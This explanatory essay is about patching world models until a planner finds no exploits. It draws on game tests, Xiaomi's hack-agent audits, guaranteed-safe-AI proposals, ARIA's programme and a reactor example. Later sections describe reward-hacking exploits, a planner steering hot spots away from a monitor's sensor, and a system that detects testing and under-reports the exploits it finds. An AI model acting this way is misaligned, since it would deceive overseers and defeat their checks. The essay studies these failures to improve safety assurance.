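The hand-written comparison covered 4,800 games, and the 95% interval for the loss is 6.5 to 11.7 points. The nine programs that passed without the tiebreak had all received samples in which it never decided a game. The tiebreak decides 2.53% of random games, so a sample of 40 has a 36% chance of including no such game. A sample of 117 would include at least one 95% of the time. Programs without the tiebreak agreed with the true game in more than 98% of the positions their planner visited, so the error barely lowered their average accuracy even in those positions.

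A more extreme case is Beacon, a game that Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, which determines the only safe move at each of eight steps. Any other move loses at once. Players who survive then guess each other's type, which they can work out from the moves they have seen. Players who know their own type always reach the guess, while two random players both reach it once in 65,536 games on average.

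Aguilar Martín wrote a program that was correct everywhere except in the final round, where it inferred the opposite type. In 2,000 random games it made no errors in 8,156 checks. By the rule of three, fewer than 0.15% of random games should reach an error, and this estimate was correct. But the planner reached the error in all 1,200 games it played and lost every one. With the correct program on both sides, every game was a draw.

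An upper limit on how often random play reaches an error also gives a limit for other players, but that limit grows exponentially with the number of moves. If a player has at most b choices at each of d moves, a skilled player can be up to b^d times as likely as a random one to reach a given error. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with b = 3 and d = 8, the factor is 6,561. After 8,000 random games without an error, the limit for a skilled player is still above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

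Testing with the planner removes most of this factor. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random Beacon games with one that the planner played using the correct rules, the test found four errors and rejected the program. If a competent reference player played half of the 8,000 Leduc games and the test found no errors, that player's chance of meeting one would be limited to 0.075%, but the limit wouldn't apply to a player with a different style. A search that explored Beacon's deepest positions first also found the error after 17 positions, but Beacon has only one safe path. In most games the number of paths grows exponentially, and a search that stops early doesn't show whether the remaining paths contain errors.

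Finding the missing tiebreak did not lead to a patch either. The language models wrote 120 programs from incomplete rules and samples of up to 200 games, and none included the tiebreak, although later samples usually showed it. Twelve more attempts also failed, even though the error messages gave the correct results. When the written rules included the tiebreak, the model coded it correctly at once.

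These results show that a perfect test score can coexist with systematic losses, but they don't show how often this happens. Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak because it was rare and important, and wrote the faulty Beacon program by hand. Nearly all the language-model results come from one family of models.

### Stopping when the attacker finds nothing

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training two large language models, describes a stopping rule of this kind. As in Avalon-M1's training, Xiaomi's agents sometimes looked up the published fix for a bug. The team removed leftover files, later project history and network access, then used a "hack agent" to look for remaining exploits. It started from examples of earlier exploits and also searched for new ones. Each cleanup exposed further weaknesses, so the team repeated the process until the agent found no successful exploit in any environment.

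Stopping when a search finds no exploit is a stronger rule than stopping after a fixed number of rounds, because it requires a failed search after the last patch. The failed search shows that the known routes no longer worked for that agent, but estimating a success rate also requires a count of attempts. If a final pass makes three independent attempts in each of 1,000 environments and all 3,000 fail, the attacker's average success rate is below about 0.1%. With that average, the attacker could still beat two of the environments half the time.

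The rule also doesn't cover the model in training, which changes as it learns from reward. Xiaomi warns that this model may find shortcuts the hack agent missed, and it audited the model's work throughout the run. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts, but each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a share just under 2% would be nearly 500 exploits per step. When the grader confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer, it set the reward to zero. That the hack agent found no exploits was therefore a reason to begin training while continuing to audit.

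### Recognizing an exploit

All these limits assume that when the search finds an exploit, it is noticed. Aguilar Martín states this as a condition of the proofs, called detectability. If a checker recognizes only a share s of the exploits that the search finds, the upper limit on the true rate after n tries with no detected exploits is about 3/(ns). For 1,000 tries, the limit is 0.3% if the checker catches every exploit and 0.6% if it catches half, and there is no limit if it catches none.

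A second experiment used a version of tic-tac-toe in which the centre square stays hidden from both players. When the instructions left out that rule, the language model's program gave players the correct view of the board only 2% of the time, yet it passed the test perfectly. The test compared complete board positions and never checked what each player could see, so more test games would not have caught the error.

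False alarms keep a patching loop going, whereas misses tend to end it too early. If a checker wrongly reports an exploit in 1% of honest attempts, 1,000 honest attempts produce about ten false reports, and the chance of none is 0.004%. A team that waits for a run with no reports would almost never stop, and it would keep patching faults that don't exist.

A written reference can reduce both errors, but the comparison has to be exact. In Xiaomi's security tasks, an agent must trigger one particular bug, and the type and location of the crash must match the original bug report. Earlier benchmarks accepted an input if it crashed the faulty program but not the repaired one, so they rejected correct inputs when the repair was incomplete. Xiaomi's team decided against language-model judges because the judges' verdicts on the same input varied.

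For ordinary coding tasks, the tests may be wrong. Xiaomi has an agent attempt each task four times, and a second agent judges the results against the task description. A solution that passes the tests but looks wrong to the judge suggests a gap in the tests, and one that fails but looks right suggests that they are too strict. The team also runs the tests on each reference solution eight times to find unstable tests. A test that fails at random 10% of the time would still pass all eight runs 43% of the time.

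Physical trials don't depend on the judge's opinion, but their results still vary by chance. If a robot's plan fails in 10% of runs, one successful trial is weak evidence that the plan is reliable, and it takes 29 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A loop that searches thousands of plans can run that many trials only on the few it selects, so it often tests only plans that a model has approved.

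### How far testing can go

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants met these limits long before learned world models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. This is reasonable because it still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing it through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years.

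Fixing faults as they appear doesn't get there much sooner. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures during tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run it for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, they had run it for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the estimated time between failures less than four times as long. Testing found the common faults first, as in the example with 100 exploits. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

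A patch can also add a fault, which could be arbitrarily worse than the one it fixed. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. In a patching loop, clean tests from before the last patch therefore count for less, and a team that needs very high reliability may have to restart its count of clean tests after every round. Their predictions also require tests that resemble actual use, which a planner's search for high scores may not.

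Computers have since made simulated tests much easier to run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini argue that with enough simulated hours, the main question becomes whether the test equipment, and the check that decides which results are correct, can be trusted. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, and say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

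Their later article separates evidence that a program's failure rate is low from evidence that it has no faults at all. Meeting a failure-rate target ten times stricter takes ten times as many failure-free hours, but an engineer who is 99% confident that a program has no faults can be at least 99% confident that it meets any such target. The difficulty is justifying the 99%, which depends on the proof and on whether its reference matches the world.

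## Refining a safety model until a planner cannot break it

Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must show regulators that their systems are safe, and Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to have the same duty. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

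Suppose an AI controller sets the feed rate of a chemical reactor. Each unit of feed releases 10 kilowatts (kW) of heat. A cooling coil removes 1 kW for every degree the reactor is above the temperature of the cooling water, 20 °C. The reactor therefore settles at 20 + 10 × the feed rate, in °C. This formula is the world model. The specification requires a temperature between 80 °C, below which the contents solidify, and 120 °C. The verifier can easily use the formula to show that every steady feed rate from 6 to 10 is safe.

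A planner rewarded for higher output chooses 10. If deposits on the coil have cut its cooling to 0.8 kW per degree, the reactor settles at 145 °C, so the certified plan is an exploit. The developers could correct the formula, let the planner search again, and repeat this until the planner finds no certified plan that fails. The published proposals rely on this loop less than one might expect.

### How the proposals use refinement

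Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The last column below is not part of their ranking.

| Level | What describes the world | What a planner could still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Any of those assumptions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Any prediction that is too optimistic |
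| 2 | Causal models from machine learning, tested against human-made models | Errors that the human-made models don't cover |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Errors the experts missed |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Wrong data about the starting conditions |
| 5 | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No model errors, but few useful specifications qualify |

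The learned world models in the robot experiments belong at Level 1. One system can mix levels, for example with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Since nobody can predict people exactly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. They ask for this kind of over-approximation wherever it is feasible.

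*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes current practice as a loop in which testers look for unsafe behaviour and developers fix what they find. It considers this inadequate because testers can miss serious failures, and it does not propose the similar loop of patching the world model until a planner fails to break it. Its scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10 and puts automated searches for failures at Levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at Level 8, where the verifier can also quantify how much of the system's state space it has not covered. In the paper's own proposal, refinement comes mainly from learning, since a learned model can keep improving as data arrive.

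The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent act only within proven limits. Dalrymple rejects the idea that a system can be deployed once skilled testers find no problems, because testers "cannot try everything".

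His plan includes several kinds of repetition. AI systems and human experts build the world model step by step, and people revise the specifications when they fall short. AI systems also resubmit their outputs until a proof checker accepts them. When the verifier finds a case that breaks the specification, that case can become training data for the planner. This last loop changes the planner but not the world model, so it can't correct the reactor's formula.

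ARIA has since changed the programme twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected frontier AI companies to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a second round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* again attributes the change to unexpectedly fast AI progress, not to difficulty in modelling physical systems. Projects from the first round will finish as planned.

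Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, she judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and gives priority to making society more resilient. She still hopes to extend the work to physical systems as the tools mature. The machine-learning money now pays for software that helps AI agents write and check proofs. If a proposed certificate fails, the software should return a counterexample for the next search. This resembles Clarke and colleagues' loop, but it corrects the certificate instead of the model.

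The programme's call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), explains why software suits this approach. Attackers who can only send data to a program have a limited set of routes, and if a proof confines the program to its specified behaviour, they have no exploit left to find. ARIA wants proofs to remove whole classes of exploit "rather than patching instances one at a time". Because a specification can be incomplete, it also funds a red team to attack the finished software. Each cycle has six weeks of building and proving, one week of attacks and one week for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. A cycle therefore ends on a fixed date, even if attacks are still succeeding. ARIA has chosen eight projects, worth £22 million in total.

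*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) comes closest to the patching loop. In this research agenda, a language model proposes a specification and writes a program that serves as the world model. A verifier checks the program and can return counterexamples, and the language model revises it. The agent then acts, collects new experience and starts again. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that learned its model in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because the robot has never seen the forklifts there, so the verifier has to mark the route as uncertified. The loop is meant to continue after deployment, since the agent is supposed to keep meeting new situations.

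| Proposal | What prompts a change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | New data | World model |
| Dalrymple | Expert review, failed proofs, weak specifications | World model, controller, specification |
| Ammann | A counterexample to a certificate | Certificate |
| ARIA's cybersecurity call | A red team's report | Working methods and the next target |
| Delgrange | A counterexample or new experience | World model and specification |

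### The argument for the loop

A developer could still use the patching loop to produce the world model and then deploy a planner on the strength of it. The argument would need five premises:

1. Developers can find the exploits before deployment.
2. They recognize an exploit when the search finds one.
3. Each patch removes an exploit without adding others.
4. There are few enough exploits to exhaust.
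5. The search is at least as strong as the planner they deploy.

If all five premises hold, then once the search finds no more exploits, the deployed planner won't find any either. A developer who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 59% chance.

If patches add new exploits, or there are too many to exhaust, the patching loop keeps running and the developers can see that it isn't working. It is more dangerous if they can't trigger some exploits, fail to recognize them or search too weakly, because the loop then stops early and its log looks like success.

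### Finding exploits before deployment

To find an exploit, we have to run the plan in the reference, which is easy when the reference is a chip design or a program. Testing a plan on the reactor is still manageable. If its contents take 600 kilojoules to warm by one degree, a feed rate of 10 with the dirty coil pushes the temperature past 120 °C at about 2 degrees a minute, so an engineer standing by can stop the test in time.

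Some plans are too dangerous to try in the real world, such as releasing a modified microbe to see whether it spreads. Developers can test such a plan in a more detailed simulation, but then errors in that simulation go unchecked.

The reference can also change after the search. Suppose the coil was clean during testing, so the formula was correct and no search could have found an exploit. The exploit appeared months later, as deposits built up. The engineers could have repeated the test with a dirty coil, but only if somebody had thought of deposits.

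### Recognizing them

A violation is easy to recognize when a sensor measures exactly what the specification limits. But a thermometer at the reactor's outlet can read 118 °C while the contents near the inlet are at 140 °C. The planner would then have an incentive to choose feed patterns that keep the hot spot away from the thermometer.

Harm to people is harder to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues note that designers can often find a proxy that matches people's judgement of harm in normal situations, but that the match may fail once a system optimizes against the proxy. A harmful plan that exploits the proxy would then pass every check. They suggest defining safety for the whole system where possible. For example, "the car must not hit anyone" is easier to write down than a correct definition of a pedestrian in a camera image. This approach helps with collisions, but less with a chatbot's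 advice, whose effects may appear much later and depend on the person's circumstances.

### Patching without adding exploits

Developers can ensure that no patch creates a new exploit by having each patch only add to the outcomes that the model allows. A plan that failed certification before such a patch will still fail afterwards. Clarke and colleagues' refinement instead removes behaviour from a model that allows too much.

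Replacing one value with another has no such guarantee. Suppose the engineers respond to the overheating by changing the coil's value from 1 to 0.8. The model now predicts 82.5 °C for a feed rate of 5 and certifies that rate. Then someone cleans the coil, the reactor settles at 70 °C and its contents solidify. If the engineers change the value back to 1, the original exploit returns.

Suppose instead that they widen the model to allow any value from 0.8 to 1. A feed rate must then keep the reactor below 120 °C with a dirty coil and above 80 °C with a clean one, which leaves rates from 6 to 8. This removes both exploits, but the plant loses a fifth of its maximum output, even on days when the coil is clean.

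Learned models are harder to patch this way because retraining can change any prediction, and a list of banned plans doesn't cover close variants.

### Few enough exploits to exhaust

The main reason for doubt is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". If designers forbid an optimizer's preferred plan, its next choice is likely to be the most similar plan that the ban doesn't cover. In his example, designers forbid a machine meant to make people happy from giving them heroin, and it looks for the closest permitted substitute. The ban doesn't change the machine's goal, so each new ban leads to another substitute.

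The long SocioHack runs behaved much as Yudkowsky would expect, with the planner rewording its plans to get around the bans. The argument is weaker when a patch corrects the cause. Once the reactor model accounts for deposits, it stops overrating every feed rate that relied on a clean coil. Bans alone can also end the loop if the best plan still allowed is a good one. That is more likely when the planner has few kinds of action. A system that can write software, hire people and move money has many more substitutes for a forbidden plan than a controller that sets one feed rate.

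ARIA also objects to patching one exploit at a time, and proposes proving that a class of failures can't occur. In software, a whole class may share one cause, such as a program writing outside its allotted memory. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI system could harm people, so the approach doesn't yet answer Yudkowsky's case.

### A search as strong as the planner

Developers have some advantages over the planner they will deploy. They can give their attacker the model's code, more computing time and many starting points, and they can use the planner as one of the attackers. They can also freeze the planner after testing so that it doesn't become stronger than the version they tested.

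One planner's failure to break a safety model does not show that a stronger planner would also fail. In the verifier-hardening study, a stronger model that could read the code still beat most of the verifiers that the team had patched against a weaker one. The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release and that users got around its precautions within a day.

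Using the deployed system as its own attacker has another weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system could detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If it did this while searching for exploits, it could report fewer than it can find, and the loop would end early.

For the reactor, a proof makes the comparison unnecessary. A controller that picks a feed rate for each hour of the day, in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 10, has about 10^48 possible schedules, far too many to search. The proof instead restricts the controller to rates from 6 to 8. At 120 °C, the feed then releases at most 80 kW, and even a dirty coil removes 80 kW, so the temperature can't rise. At 80 °C, the feed releases at least 60 kW, and a clean coil removes 60 kW, so the temperature can't fall. A reactor that starts between 80 and 120 °C therefore stays there under every permitted schedule.

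The proof holds even if the coil's condition changes from minute to minute, as long as its cooling stays between 0.8 and 1 kW per degree. The engineers still have to check that the cooling stays in that range and that the reactor heats evenly, but they can measure both, and they no longer have to judge whether their search was strong enough.

### Whether proofs can cover the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Andrew Dickson doubts that this approach works beyond simple systems. A proof about a machine covers only a symbolic description of it. Dickson thinks nobody can model something as complex as a human body accurately enough, or collect enough data about its starting condition. At best, the guarantees would be approximate and cover short periods. People would also have to inspect the physical machine to know that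 it matches the description in the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that developers have to infer from data. They propose including this uncertainty in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

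With ε = 0.001 and one step an hour, the guarantee is 97.6% for a day and about 0.02% for a year. To reach 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in a million. This supports Dickson's point about short periods, although the formula gives only a lower limit and many model errors do no harm. The value of ε also has to hold for the steps the planner takes. An error rate measured in ordinary operation may be far lower than the rate for a planner that seeks out the model's mistakes.

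Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to prefer an explicit model, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate enough. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI needs to predict only the route it takes, while a verifier has to be right about every route it certifies.

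Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed hardware that is guaranteed to reveal tampering. Such hardware would reduce the need for physical inspections, but people would still have to check the first devices.

### Narrowing the domain

The most direct way to end the patching loop is to use the model only where it has few errors. Dalrymple's criteria for an early demonstration describe such cases. Scientists should already understand the system and be able to measure it in enough detail, and small differences in its starting state shouldn't swamp the predictions. One of his candidates is balancing supply and demand on a power grid, which is hard because the grid has many parts, not because the science is unknown.

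A narrow system also does less. Under Dalrymple's original plan, countries would agree to use advanced AI only with guarantees, provided that this looked achievable within 15 years and would bring at least 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. The proofs also take work, and according to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI is reducing this work. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models wrote verified programs from specifications for 82% of the tasks in one programming language and 27% in another.

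A proof also stops applying when conditions change. For example, the reactor's proof would not cover a new feedstock that releases 12 kW per unit instead of 10.

### Predicting a range of outcomes

Over-approximations, also called envelope models, usually reduce performance somewhat, but a wide envelope can also make a task impossible. In the reactor example, if the engineers know little about the coil, they might allow any cooling figure from 0.5 to 1. At 0.5 the feed rate must be at most 5, and at 1 it must be at least 6. No rate meets both conditions, so the verifier can't certify any plan.

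Engineers can change the plant instead of the model. If they clean the coil whenever its cooling falls to 0.8, the narrower range holds and rates from 6 to 8 are available again. The guarantee then depends on maintenance and can be false if a cleaning is missed.

### Penalizing unfamiliar plans

A developer who can't state a range can lower the score of plans that leave well-tested regions. MOPO does this for learned world models, and *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the defences for a model's predicted dynamics. At each step, MOPO subtracts a penalty proportional to an estimate of the model's error. If the penalty is always at least as large as the damage the error could do, a plan's penalized score never exceeds its true value, though the planner may still choose a poor plan.

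The guarantee depends on the error estimate. In practice, a neural network usually supplies that estimate, and a planner can look for plans where the network is confident but wrong. The patching loop then continues with exploits of the estimate. A large penalty makes these exploits rarer, but it also keeps the planner close to what people have already tried.

### Limiting the planner

Developers can also weaken the search. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposes a planner that chooses at random among good plans instead of taking the best-scoring one. This planner, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of ordinary plans, such as the schedules that human operators write. It ranks these plans by their value in the model and draws one from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it draws from the best tenth.

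No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of a plan drawn from that distribution, even if the model is wrong in ways nobody has discovered. A maximizer has no such limit, since it can choose with certainty a plan that had a one-in-a-billion chance in the base distribution.

This makes ordinary testing more useful than it is for a maximizer. Suppose operators have run 10,000 daily schedules without overheating the reactor. By the rule of three, their failure rate is probably below 0.03% a day. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that draws whole-day schedules of the same kind then has a failure rate below 0.3% a day. This limit requires no patches to the model, but it still allows about one failure a year. A q of 0.5 would cut the limit to about one failure in five years, but the schedules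 would improve less on the operators' own.

The limit also weakens if the quantilizer makes many separate choices. If it picks each hour's feed rate separately with q = 0.1, some daily schedules could become up to 10^24 times as likely as in the base distribution, so it has to choose the whole schedule at once. If good plans are extremely rare in the base distribution, as they might be for a new scientific problem, the quantilizer is very unlikely to pick one.

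Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the pressure to exploit errors differently, by requiring a specification that can be fully satisfied. Once a controller keeps the temperature between 80 and 120 °C as specified, it gains nothing more on safety. But if it is also rewarded for output, it can still gain by exploiting errors at the edge of that range.

### Falling back when the world departs from the model

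Some exploits will remain, so the last change adds a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions, and the backup takes over when they disagree. Dalrymple describes a backup that trades performance on the task for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple and colleagues add that switching a system off is not always safe. For example, a moving self-driving car still needs a controller.

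In the reactor, the backup could stop the feed. The contents would then cool and solidify, which would ruin the batch but protect the vessel. Suppose the vessel can withstand 140 °C and the reactor is running at a feed rate of 8 and a temperature of 120 °C. If a partial blockage reduces the cooling to 0.6 kW per degree, the temperature takes about 15 minutes to reach 140 °C. If the cooling pump stops completely, it takes two and a half minutes. A backup that needs three minutes to stop the reaction would handle the blockage but not the pump failure, so the engineers would have to run the reactor at a lower temperature or install a second pump.

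The monitor would miss the hot spot because the outlet thermometer doesn't measure it, so the readings agree with the model. It works best against errors that develop slowly and show up in the measurements, such as deposits on the coil. Each alarm reveals an exploit after deployment, so the engineers still have to patch the model and repeat the proof before they return control to the planner.
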